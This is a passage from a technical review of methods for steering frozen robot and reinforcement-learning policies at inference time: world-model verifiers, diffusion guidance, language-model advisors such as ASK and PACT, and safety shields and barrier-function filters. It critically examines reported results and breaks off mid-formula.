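Later work on robots has often limited the planner's task by having the frozen policy propose plausible movements, so that the world model only has to predict how they will turn out. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a method called *ViTaL*, whose world model predicts both camera images and touch-sensor readings. Touch matters in tasks such as moving liquid with a pipette, where a camera can show which cup the robot is approaching but not how hard it is squeezing.

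ViTaL first extends ten proposals to 16 steps in the world model, and a visual verifier picks the one that makes the most progress. The system then adds noise to the chosen movement and removes it while adjusting the movement towards the desired contact, such as a light or firm grasp. Wu and colleagues tested it on wiping, inserting a peg and transferring liquid, with 20 trials per task. ViTaL raised overall success by 51% over the policy alone. It beat methods that used only vision or only touch by at least 33%, and a method that added the visual and touch scores by at least 20%. When the scores were added, the visual score could dominate, so the robot headed for the right cup but spilled the liquid.

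They also measured how often their verifiers agreed with people about which of two attempts was better. Agreement ranged from 70% to 100%, depending on the task and the sense. It was about the same whether the verifiers scored real observations or the world model's predictions, which suggests that scoring errors mattered more here than prediction errors. Prediction errors may matter more in longer plans. If a model predicted each step correctly 98% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would be right about the sixteenth step only 72% of the time. Wu and colleagues warn that such errors accumulate, especially in predictions of subtle contact.

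### Guiding a diffusion policy

Unlike best-of-N, which selects from finished proposals, *guidance* changes a proposal while the policy is still generating it. Guidance is most common with diffusion policies.

A diffusion policy learns by repairing damaged examples. During training, a program adds random noise to demonstrated actions, and a network $\epsilon$ learns to predict that noise. At inference, the policy starts with pure noise $a^K$ and removes some of it in each of $K$ steps:

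$$a^{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(a^k - \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_k}}\,\epsilon(a^k, o, k)\right) + \sigma_k z$$

Here $a^k$ is the partly denoised action and $o$ is the observation. The constant $\alpha_k$ controls how much noise the step removes, $\bar{\alpha}_k$ is the product of these constants up to step $k$, and $\sigma_k z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The last step produces $a^0$, an action like those in the demonstrations.

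For guidance, the developer also needs a score $R(a, o)$ whose gradient can be calculated. The gradient $\nabla_a R$ gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the score fastest. The method uses it to change the noise prediction:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(a^k, o, k) - \lambda \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_k}\;\nabla_{a^k} R(a^k, o)$$

The policy subtracts the predicted noise from the action, so subtracting the gradient from the prediction moves the action towards a higher score. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. *Flow-matching* policies predict a direction of movement instead of noise, so the method adds the gradient to that direction.

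In the ideal case, guidance multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that depends on its score:

$$\pi'(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\, e^{\lambda R(a, o)}$$

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and its policy goes left 90% of the time. If the right-hand route scores 3 points higher and $\lambda = 1$, the odds of going right rise from 0.1 : 0.9 to about 2.0 : 0.9, so the robot goes right 69% of the time. Early in denoising, a small push is enough to send an action that could still go either way to the right, and the policy then fills in the details of the movement.

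Methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, compare predicted outcomes with pictures. The user supplies images of wanted outcomes $g_i^+$ and unwanted ones $g_j^-$. A dynamics model $h$ predicts how the scene will look well after the action, and the score is

$$R = \log \sum_i e^{-\lVert \phi(g_i^+) - h \rVert^2/\sigma} - \log \sum_j e^{-\lVert \phi(g_j^-) - h \rVert^2/\sigma}$$

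where $\phi$ is a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is high when the predicted scene resembles any of the wanted images and none of the unwanted ones. The dynamics model must judge half-denoised actions, so Du and Song also trained it on actions with added noise.

DynaGuide was tested in CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a switch, a button, a sliding door and coloured blocks. With guidance, the robot performed the wanted behaviour on the fixed parts of the desk 70% of the time, 8.7 times as often as without it. The unguided rate was low because the base policy received no instruction and chose fairly evenly among everything it could do, so it often competently performed a different behaviour. The result is good evidence that guidance can select a known skill, but it provides little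 evidence about whether guidance can rescue a skill that breaks down in new conditions.

*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gets the score from a vision-language model, which divides the task into stages and writes a short program to score actions in each. The program measures quantities such as the distance between the gripper and a point on an object, so the system can calculate a gradient. VLS denoises a batch of actions together. It pushes them apart at first to keep them varied, and later copies those with high scores and drops others. The success rate fell almost to zero when Liu and colleagues removed the gradient, but removing either of the other two techniques had much less effect.

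VLS reached 87% on CALVIN's fixed parts and 94% on its blocks, with 600 episodes per task. Its advantage over earlier steering methods, including DynaGuide, is up to 31 points in the paper's summary but 15 to 25 points in the detailed comparison.

On LIBERO-PRO, a harder simulated benchmark that moves objects or changes the task after training, VLS raised a frozen policy's average success rate from 23.7% to 36.8% over 20 episodes per task. The gain varied widely between groups of tasks. With moved objects, success rose from 16% to 45% in one group but only from 41% to 42% in another.

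In PPGuide, the score comes from the classifier that Wang and colleagues train on the policy's own attempts. It isn't clear from a recording of a failed attempt which moment caused the failure, so they first train a network to predict the outcome of an attempt from its parts. The network gives more weight to the parts that help most with the prediction. Wang and colleagues label those parts as relevant to success or failure, then train the classifier to recognise similar moments while the robot is running.

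Across eight simulated tasks, each tested with two saved versions of the policy, the change in success rate ranged from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 12 and averaged a rise of about 5. All the success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each was measured over 50 attempts and has a standard error of up to 7 points. Most of the individual gains could therefore be due to chance, although success rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Wang and colleagues reported the best results from a limited search over settings. If they searched on the same episodes they reported, the true gains are probably smaller.

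### When guidance is too strong

Increasing $\lambda$ gives the score more weight relative to the policy. Du and Song explain that this eventually fails because a large gradient pushes the half-denoised action into a region that the policy never saw in training, so its next noise prediction is poor. The errors grow over the remaining steps, and the robot's movement becomes jerky or incoherent. PPGuide reports that, on a task where the robot fits a square part onto a peg, success rises with guidance strength up to a point, after which stronger guidance can make the policy unstable.

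One remedy is to repeat each denoising step several times so that the policy can bring the action back to something plausible. Du and Song found that this allowed stronger guidance without spoiling the movement. Wang and colleagues got worse results with it. Repeated steps lowered the success of even their unguided policy in 14 of 16 comparisons, and they do not explain why. A developer should probably test this remedy on validation contexts before adopting it.

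Another remedy is to vary the strength of the guidance. VLS guides strongly when the current movement scores badly and weakens the guidance as the score improves, leaving fine manipulation to the policy. PPGuide pushes away from failure much more strongly than it pulls towards success, because a successful action, such as closing the gripper on an object, is right only at one point in the task, and a constant pull towards it would disrupt the rest.

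Policies that generate actions as a sequence of tokens show a similar trade-off. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) used a policy whose tokens describe each movement in order, from its overall shape to its fine details. When a person presses a direction key, the system converts the key press into tokens for a movement in that direction and inserts them at the start of the sequence. The person takes the place of the verifier, and the policy generates the remaining tokens, which fill in the details of the movement.

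In a test with four blocks around a bowl, the number of inserted tokens had a large effect:

| Tokens inserted | Robot picks the intended block | Directness of the path (1 is a straight line) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

One token was too weak to determine the direction. With six, the robot tended to overshoot because the policy had less influence over the movement. Tokens inserted later in the sequence affected only details and often did not change which block the robot chose.

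Seven people then used the system on two household tasks. The policy alone put a banana in a drawer and closed it in 10.0% of attempts, compared with 72.5% when people steered. The other task was to swap two sponges using an empty plate. The policy has no memory of what it has already moved and never completed the swap alone. It scored 16.7% through partial credit, and steering raised the score to 93.8%. These large improvements depend on someone watching the robot.

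### What "without retraining" leaves out

Many of these methods require someone to train another network first:

| Method | What its developers trained or collected | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| V-GPS | a value function, from about 175,000 recorded robot episodes | a pretrained language encoder |
| FOREWARN, in Li and colleagues' comparison | a world model and a verifier, from 100 demonstrations and 200 policy runs per task | a pretrained vision-language model |
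| ViTaL | a world model, with 250 extra policy runs per task | pretrained image, touch and reward models |
| DynaGuide | a dynamics model, from recordings of people operating robots | a pretrained image encoder; pictures of wanted outcomes |
| PPGuide | two classifiers, from runs of five saved versions of the policy | a policy that already succeeds sometimes |
| VERITAS | nothing | a vision-language model and an object detector |
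| VLA-Pilot | nothing | a multimodal language model and image models |
| VLS | nothing | a vision-language model, image models and a depth camera |
| Token steering | nothing | a person |

The recordings for V-GPS can serve many policies and tasks, so a new user may not have to collect any. ViTaL's 250 runs are specific to one task, so fine-tuning the policy might take less work. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations performed about as well as VLA-Pilot. VERITAS, VLA-Pilot and VLS need no new training because they use large models that other organisations have already trained. The developer avoids collecting data but has to rely on a general model's assessment of an unfamiliar scene, and may have to wait for its output.

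### Behaviour the policy never proposes

The main objection to selection is already visible in the formula: when $p = 0$, the result is 0. Li and colleagues' real-robot results show what happens as $p$ gets small. These are average success rates:

| Task | Policy alone | V-GPS | FOREWARN | VLA-Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handling a mug | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| handling a bag | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
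| flipping a basket | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| clearing a table | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| clearing a table with two arms | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| closing a zip with two arms | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

V-GPS and FOREWARN select among fixed proposals. VLA-Pilot also alters the best proposals, so it can reach actions outside the original set. V-GPS and FOREWARN did nearly as well as VLA-Pilot on the mug and the bag, where the policy often succeeded on its own, but helped much less on the last three tasks.

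The methods in this table also use different verifiers, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from altering the proposals. A simulated experiment gives a closer comparison by keeping VLA-Pilot's scoring and replacing the alteration step with plain selection. Over six tasks with 250 episodes each, the policy alone averaged 0.50, selection 0.54 and the full method 0.65. On the hardest task, plugging in a charger, the figures were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.11. The full method scores about ten times as many candidates as a single round of selection, so some of its advantage may come from extra search. However, Li and colleagues show that drawing more proposals doesn't guarantee a workable one for the zip task.

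These results only partly answer the objection. Altering proposals helps find behaviour that the policy rarely produces, but the policy succeeded at least occasionally on every one of these tasks. VLA-Pilot's altered proposals are also designed to stay close to what the policy would normally do.

Guidance has a similar limit in theory, because the ideal formula multiplies the policy's probability by a positive factor, which leaves an action with probability 0 at 0. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't depend on a rare action appearing among the samples. Du and Song report that guidance did better than selection with the same score when the desired behaviour was uncommon. In practice, guidance is approximate and can push an action outside the policy's usual range. This occasionally produces something new and useful, but it is also how guidance that is too strong produces incoherent movement.

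The most interesting cases are those where the unsteered policy never succeeded. In one of VLS's real-robot tests, Liu and colleagues replaced a familiar banana with a mug that the policy had not been trained on. The policy scored 0 in 20 trials and VLS scored 40%. Liu and colleagues describe this as success in 40% of trials, but a correct grasp earned half credit, so 40% could mean 8 complete successes or 16 grasps with no successful placement. The unsteered policy's 20 failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. In Chan and Kao's experiment, the policy always picked the wrong block for two particular instructions. Inserted tokens raised its success on both from 0% to 100%, and the person had to steer less than a quarter of the movement.

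In both experiments, though, the robot could already grasp objects and put them down, but it did not choose the right object or could not apply its grasp to a new shape. Du and Song also report that DynaGuide produced a novel behaviour on a real robot, which they attribute to the dynamics model's broader training data.

*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes such recombination explicit. Its policy contains a map of the stages of a task, which a vision-language model can rearrange to follow a new instruction. A robot that has learned to put a can in a bin and a mug on a shelf might then put the can on the shelf. The policy followed new preferences in 70.9% of simulated attempts and 92.5% of real ones. However, the developer must build this structure into the policy from the start, so the method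 can't help an ordinary policy that is already failing.

None of these experiments shows steering producing a basic movement that the policy could not already make. If a developer samples a policy many times and finds neither the behaviour nor its parts, it is better to retrain the policy, add a separately trained module, or use a planner that generates its own actions.

Steering can also reduce the work of retraining when the policy already produces the desired behaviour, but rarely. Zhang and Shah collected 656 successful simulated attempts from their steered policy and fine-tuned the original policy on them. The fine-tuned policy stacked blocks in 59.2% of attempts without steering, up from 31.3%. Nobody had to demonstrate the task, but the training data could include only successes that the original policy could reach with steering.

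## Consulting a language model when the policy is uncertain

A language model can suggest actions that the policy would never propose, which avoids the main limit of choosing among the policy's own proposals. However, it is much slower than a small policy network and also makes mistakes. ASK (Adaptive Safety through Knowledge), the FrozenLake system from Monteiro and colleagues, therefore queries a language model only when the policy appears uncertain.

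### How ASK works

ASK repeats these steps until the episode ends:

1. The frozen policy receives the observation and chooses an action.
2. The program runs the same observation through the policy network 100 times with dropout (the random zeroing of internal values described earlier) at a rate of 20%. Each pass therefore gives slightly different action probabilities.
3. The program calculates an uncertainty score from the 100 sets of probabilities.
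4. If the score is below a threshold $\tau$, the agent takes the policy's action.
5. Otherwise, the program queries the language model, and the agent takes the action in the model's answer. If the answer isn't a valid action, the agent takes the policy's action after all.

Keeping dropout on after training (*Monte Carlo dropout*) is a substitute for training many separate networks and comparing their outputs. Repeated passes through the same network should agree in familiar situations and may disagree in unfamiliar ones. The technique works best if the policy was also trained with dropout. A policy trained without it may need another measure of uncertainty, so ASK is slightly harder to add to an existing policy than it seems.

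The prompt gives the positions of the agent and the goal, the four neighbouring tiles, and the tile two steps away in each direction. It also includes the policy's chosen action as an "autopilot" suggestion. Monteiro and colleagues instruct the language model to replace an unsafe suggestion and, if several moves are safe, to choose one that brings the agent closer to the goal. They use the model without further training.

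### Two kinds of uncertainty

Let $p_i$ be the action probabilities from pass $i$, and let $\bar{p}$ be their average over all $N$ passes. The *entropy* of a set of probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, is higher when they are spread more evenly over the actions. The two quantities that ASK adds together are equivalent to:

$$U_e = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} H(p_i)$$

$$U_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} H(p_i)$$

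*Epistemic* uncertainty measures how much the passes differ and is meant to reflect a lack of experience, which more training could fix. *Aleatoric* uncertainty measures how evenly each pass spreads its probability over the actions and is meant to reflect ambiguity in the situation.

Suppose there are two actions and two passes. The same total can arise in very different ways:

| Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Ambiguity $U_a$ | Disagreement $U_e$ | Total |
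|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

(The parts in the first row add up to 0.70 only because of rounding.) The totals match because the average entropy of the passes cancels out in the sum, which leaves only the entropy of the average probabilities:

$$U_e + U_a = H(\bar{p})$$

The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows, so the total is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With a threshold of 0.5, ASK would query the language model in both cases.

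The policy may well need help when the passes conflict, but it may not when every pass gives (0.5, 0.5). On open ice, moving right and moving down can be equally good, so a query would be wasted. Equal probabilities can also arise because two contexts look identical to the policy but require different actions, as in Biedenkapp's example. A language model can help in that case only if its prompt contains information that the policy lacks.

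### Confident mistakes

A policy can also be wrong without being uncertain. Suppose all 100 passes assign a probability of 99% to a move into a hole and split the remaining 1% equally among the other three actions. The total uncertainty is about 0.07, and the disagreement is 0. The lowest threshold that Monteiro and colleagues considered was 0.10, so ASK would not query the language model, and the agent would fall into the hole.

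*ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of failure to motivate a later system, ASK+. In its example, a door has moved since training, but the observation looks familiar, so the agent "follows its value function confidently toward failure". But ASK+ also relies on the policy's uncertainty, so it would probably miss this failure too. Checking the proposed action against the map, however confident the policy is, would be a more reliable safeguard.

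### Results on FrozenLake

Monteiro and colleagues tested ASK with seven language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They used an automated search on validation maps to choose the threshold for each model and map size. Each test score comes from 100 episodes, so a reward of 0.95 means the agent reached the goal 95 times.

In the first experiment, each policy ran on new maps of the same size as its training maps. The policies alone scored 0.93 on 6×6 maps, 0.86 on 7×7 and 0.79 on 8×8. Adding a language model never raised a score by more than 0.01, and the 3-billion-weight (3B) model lowered the 8×8 score to 0.71.

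The policy failed on 21 of 100 episodes on the 8×8 map, which doesn't fit Monteiro and colleagues' suggestion that these maps were too easy to leave much room for improvement. If the start and goal are in opposite corners, as is standard, the shortest 8×8 route takes 14 moves. The average episode lasted only 12.5, so the failed ones must have been short, and the agent must usually have fallen into a hole. The prompt would have shown that hole on a neighbouring tile. Yet the 32B model, which ASK consulted at 43% of steps, never changed an action. Either it left fatal moves unchanged despite this information, or the policy's uncertainty was too low at those moments to trigger a query. The second explanation seems more likely, because the same model changed about half of the policy's actions in the next experiment.

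Monteiro and colleagues define the overwrite rate as the share of consultations in which the language model changes the action, but the rates they report appear to be shares of all steps. In one validation run, for instance, the intervention rate and the overwrite rate are both 61.68%. On 8×8 maps, ASK consulted the 14B model at 4.32% of steps, and the overwrite rate was 3.20%. If that rate is also a share of all steps, the model changed the policy's action in about three quarters of its consultations.

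In the second experiment, the policy trained on 8×8 maps ran on smaller ones:

| Test maps | 8×8 policy alone | With 1.5B model | With 14B model | With 32B model | With 72B model | Policy trained on this size, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 | not reported |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 | not reported |
| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
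| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The two largest models improved results by far more than chance could explain. The 0.5B, 3B and 7B models never reached the goal. The 7B model changed 96% of the policy's actions on 4×4 maps, and all its runs continued until the step limit.

### Where the improvement came from

The intervention rate was 100% in all the tests on smaller maps, so the language model decided every move, with the policy's suggestion in its prompt. A version of ASK that always queried the language model, without an uncertainty score, would have produced the same results, so these tests provide no evidence that uncertainty is a good way to decide when to query.

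It is also unclear how much the policy contributed. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the policy and the language model each fail alone but succeed together, yet they report no scores for the language model alone on 4×4 or 5×5 maps, where ASK did best. On larger maps, they describe its scores as near zero on the test maps but as high as 0.60 to 0.80 on the 6×6 validation maps. The models had not trained on either set, so such a large difference probably comes from a change in the set-up or a mistake. ASK with the 72B model scored 0.74 on the 6×6 validation maps, which is within the range for a language model alone.

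Replacing the policy's suggestions to ASK with random ones would help settle the question. If the score stayed the same, the policy's suggestions would be contributing nothing to it.

Other details suggest that the validation and test runs used different settings. On 7×7 maps, ASK consulted the 32B model at 0% of steps in validation and 100% in the test, although Monteiro and colleagues say they fixed the thresholds beforehand. Runs that went in circles stopped after 100 steps in validation but after 61 in the test. These discrepancies don't explain a rise from 0.00 to 0.95, but they make smaller differences between models less trustworthy.

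Monteiro and colleagues don't report results for a policy retrained on maps of mixed sizes, which would be an obvious alternative to ASK. The nearest comparison is in the last column of the table, where policies trained on the right size scored 0.18 higher than ASK with the 72B model on both 6×6 and 7×7 maps. On this evidence, retraining looks better for a developer who can generate maps of the right size.

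A short hand-written program would be another useful comparison, since a few lines of code could follow the prompt's instructions to avoid holes and edges and move closer to the goal. Such a program would sometimes get stuck behind a row of holes, probably more often on larger maps, where ASK also did worse. Monteiro and colleagues say they were not trying to outperform specialised planners, which is reasonable for a demonstration of a general method. But it is unclear whether a language model's broad knowledge was necessary here.

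### ASK+ on partially observed tasks

ASK+ gives the language model more context, for tasks in which the agent sees only part of its environment. In *ASK in the Dark*, Monteiro and colleagues tested it on three:

- In FourRooms, the agent must find a goal in a 19×19 grid while seeing only a 7×7 area.
- In DoorKey, it must find a key, unlock a door and reach the goal.
- In HigherLower, it sees one playing card and predicts whether the next will be higher or lower.

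With ASK's original prompt, the language model almost never changed an action. The ASK+ prompt for the navigation tasks adds a map of the cells seen so far, the positions visited and the recent actions. It also previews the result of each possible move and lets the model reason briefly before answering. The tests used 2B and 4B models from the newer Qwen3.5 family, with 100 episodes per task:

| Task and measure | Policy alone | 2B model alone | 4B model alone | ASK+ with 2B | ASK+ with 4B |
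|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourRooms, success | 53% | 34% | 69% | 70% | 69% |
| DoorKey, success | 89% | 0% | 62% | 93% | 93% |
| HigherLower, correct predictions | 72% | 73% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

The FourRooms result with the 2B model is the best evidence in these studies that a policy and a language model can do better together than either does alone. The gain of 17 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so it is probably real. The threshold was also useful, because ASK+ consulted the model at only 20% of steps and changed 2% of actions. With the 4B model, however, ASK+ did no better than the language model alone, and the policy helped only by reducing the number of queries.

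The FourRooms experiment also did not use the best available policy. A version saved earlier in training succeeded in 63% of episodes without help and 71% with ASK+. Using validation episodes to select that version would probably have provided more than half of the improvement without a language model.

On DoorKey, ASK+ succeeded in only four more episodes than the policy alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language models did worse by themselves, so the policy was important there.

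HigherLower is a weak test of the language model's reasoning because the prompt nearly gives the answer. In one example, the current card is a 9, the prompt lists 16 higher cards and 29 lower ones remaining, and the recommendation is "LOWER". One line of code could compare the two counts and choose the larger. The policy receives only the 9, and Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt provides as much information as an optimal card-counting strategy would have.

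They conclude that the original ASK needed more context rather than a larger model. Their comparison of prompts only partly supports this. In FourRooms, adding the map and history left the success rate at about 55%. It rose to 70% when the model could also reason briefly, but they didn't test brief reasoning without the map, so the map's contribution is unknown.

All three tasks share the problem described earlier, that the policy can't observe what it needs. The policies also had no memory, so a policy with memory would be a fairer comparison. Monteiro and colleagues suggest this as future work for HigherLower.

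### Checking a whole plan before acting

ASK and ASK+ ask for one action at a time, so nothing commits the agent to a route. Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, present a system called PACT that asks for a complete plan and checks it first. PACT works as follows:

1. A language model proposes the first action. A hand-written simulator predicts where it leads, and the model proposes the next action from there, until the plan reaches the goal or a length limit.
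2. A program checks whether the plan is possible, avoids every hole and reaches the goal. If it doesn't, the program describes the problem and the model tries again.
3. The policy controls the agent in the meantime. If its epistemic uncertainty exceeds 0.1, the agent waits for the plan, up to a time limit.
4. Once a plan passes the check, the agent follows it and ignores the policy. If the agent isn't where the plan expects, the language model guides it to the nearest point on the route.

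Using only epistemic uncertainty keeps the agent from waiting just because two moves are equally good. The policy can still make confident mistakes, but PACT prepares a plan even when the policy is certain, and that plan can prevent them if it is ready in time.

Gavenski and colleagues tested PACT with a 2B model on new maps of the sizes used in training. They also tested SayCan, an earlier method that they adapted so that the policy's value function scores the language model's suggestions:

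| Maps | Policy alone | 2B model alone | ASK | SayCan | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 6×6, slippery | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 8×8 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

ASK scored slightly below the policy alone in all three settings. The 2B model alone reached the goal in more than 40% of episodes, which casts further doubt on the near-zero scores reported for much larger language models in the original ASK study.

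The simulator helps explain PACT's perfect score on 8×8 maps. When the ice isn't slippery and the simulator has the correct map, any plan that passes the check will reach the goal. The language model only has to produce one such plan in several attempts, and its prompt already lists the unsafe moves. An exhaustive search with the same simulator could find one almost instantly. Gavenski and colleagues don't include such a search in their comparison, so their results are stronger evidence for checking plans than for using a language model to write them.

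The result on slippery maps needs confirmation. PACT's reward and episode length there are 0.93 ± 0.26 and 9.5 ± 1.9, exactly the figures reported for the policy alone on maps that aren't slippery. A 6×6 route takes at least 10 moves, so with a 93% success rate and an average length of 9.5, successful episodes could have averaged only slightly more than 10 moves. This is hard to reconcile with PACT slipping often enough to replan almost three times per episode. The matching figures may be a copying error.

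PACT also needs a model of how the environment works. A simulator is easy to write for FrozenLake but much harder for a robot that handles soft or fragile objects. Gavenski and colleagues suggest learning the model from data, but the check would then be only as reliable as the learned model.

### Using the advice during training instead

A language model can also advise an agent while it learns. Its mistakes then matter less, because the agent can discover from the reward that the advice was bad. Three designs differ in the form of the advice:

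| Design | What the language model supplies | Needed after training? |
|---|---|---|
| entropy-triggered advice | an action when the policy is undecided | no |
| hints as observations | a suggested action as an extra input | yes, unless the policy also works without hints |
| generated demonstrations | a program that performs the task, perhaps badly | no |

The studies below measure how well agents learn their training tasks, so they provide no direct evidence of how agents perform in new conditions. Faster learning could still make it more practical to retrain a policy on a wider range of environments.

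Merler, Bonetta and Magnini used a trigger similar to ASK's in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*. They trained PPO on images of a single 8×8 FrozenLake map. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, divided by its maximum so that the score runs from 0 to 1. When the score exceeded 0.9, the program took advice from the vision-language model with a probability of 10%. A policy that assigned its four actions probabilities of 45%, 25%, 15% and 15% would still exceed this threshold, with a score of 0.92. The program stored each answer for reuse, and PPO learned from the advised action as if the policy had chosen it.

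All five guided training runs learned to reach the goal reliably, while some unguided runs stayed near zero throughout. The vision-language model, a 4B version of Google's Gemma 3, failed completely when it controlled the agent on its own. Its advice could still help because an agent that never reaches the goal gets no reward to learn from, and a few sensible moves may be enough to get it there. The program queried the model only during about the first 18,000 of the 500,000 training steps, and guidance added only about five minutes to an 85-minute run. Merler and colleagues did not compare their method with a simpler aid to exploration, such as a bonus for visiting new states.

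In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025), the agent decides whether to follow a language model's advice. Every few steps, the model suggests an action, and the agent receives it as part of its observation, with a flag that shows whether a hint is available. In a manual check of 30 hints, 73% matched the best action, but with so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 86%.

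The agents were trained on three BabyAI grid-world tasks. On the easiest, agents with hints reached a 50% success rate after 120,000 steps, compared with 1.08 million without hints. On the hardest, hints every five steps raised final success from 17.2% to 29.5%, but hints every ten steps raised it only to 18.9%. Adding the written instructions to the five-step version lowered success to 20.4%, though it should not have hurt, so the benefit of hints may be unstable. Agents given perfect hints from a planner reached 42.1%, which suggests that inaccurate hints were only part of the difficulty.

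Generated demonstrations avoid the expense of querying a language model throughout training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a language model write a program of simple rules, such as picking up the key when it is directly ahead. Running the program produces demonstrations, and the agent also takes some of its exploratory moves from it. A person had to inspect the program's behaviour and request corrections, around six times for the longest task.

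Copying the program's actions would also copy its mistakes. Kadkol and Wong therefore trained a network to imitate the program, ran that network, and estimated the average return $V(o)$ that followed each observation. They then initialised the agent's action values as

$$Q(o, a) = V(o) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The agent starts with an estimate of which situations are promising but no preference among actions. For example, it might value standing near an open door but still have to learn how to open one.

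They tested this on a task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and collect a box. They replaced one or two of the program's eight skills with random actions. An ordinary agent learned almost nothing. When the program moved at random instead of walking to the box, its return was about 0.2, but the agent that learned from it eventually reached about 0.9. An agent trained directly on the program's actions started better, then fell to nearly zero and recovered only partly.

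Those faulty programs still had access to the full state of the environment. In a separate test, Kadkol and Wong wrote programs that used only the agent's limited view and trained agents directly on the programs' actions. On the same task, the worst program reacted only to the cell directly ahead and often attempted the steps in the wrong order. The agent that learned from it levelled off at a return of about 0.1.

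## What safety guarantees each approach can give

A remedy can raise a policy's average return and still leave it dangerous in some situations. Someone who calls a method safe may be making any of three claims, illustrated here with a car that brakes for obstacles:

| Claim | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| no violation if a model of the environment is correct | the car never hits an obstacle, provided its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second | the model may be wrong |
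| a failure rate below some limit, with a stated confidence | with 95% confidence, the car crashes on fewer than 1% of roads | the roads in use may differ from those sampled for the test |
| a measured improvement | the car crashed on 3 of 100 test roads instead of 10 | nothing limits the failures that remain |

The evidence for curricula, steering and language-model advice is mostly measured improvements. Stronger claims require either a model or a carefully sampled test.

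### How to build a shield

A *shield* blocks or replaces actions that could break a stated safety rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute one automatically. Their main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank, where an agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The construction has four steps:

1. **Write the safety rule.** The tank must never run dry or fill up, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.
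2. **Build an abstract model.** Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, which doesn't affect the rule.
3. **Find the states from which safety can be maintained.** This step treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks any flow the model allows and the controller picks a valve position. A program starts with every state that obeys the rule, removes those from which the environment can force a violation, and repeats until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining states are the *winning region*.
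4. **Block every action that could lead out of the winning region.**

The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres in that time, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the valve could reopen.

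A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second option works with a frozen policy, so it is extrinsic. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one. Otherwise it substitutes an arbitrary safe action, which may not help with the task. On FrozenLake, for example, a shield could keep an agent out of every hole, but the agent could still run out of time before reaching the goal.

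Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shielded agent, whatever its policy and however badly trained, can break the rule only after the environment does something the model excludes. But the construction treats every state after such an event as won, so the shield then allows all actions. If a leak drained the tank faster than the model permits, the agent would lose its protection when it most needed it. It would be sensible to have the same event trigger an alarm or a backup controller.

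### Barrier functions and predictive filters

A robot's positions and speeds vary continuously, so listing every state is usually impractical. A *safety filter* instead checks each proposed action and changes it only as much as safety requires.

One kind of filter uses a *control barrier function*, $h(s)$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give a condition for systems that act in discrete steps:

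$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1$$

The safety margin may shrink by a fixed proportion at each step, but it can't become negative. If the policy proposes action $a_\pi$ and a model $f$ predicts the next state, the filter executes

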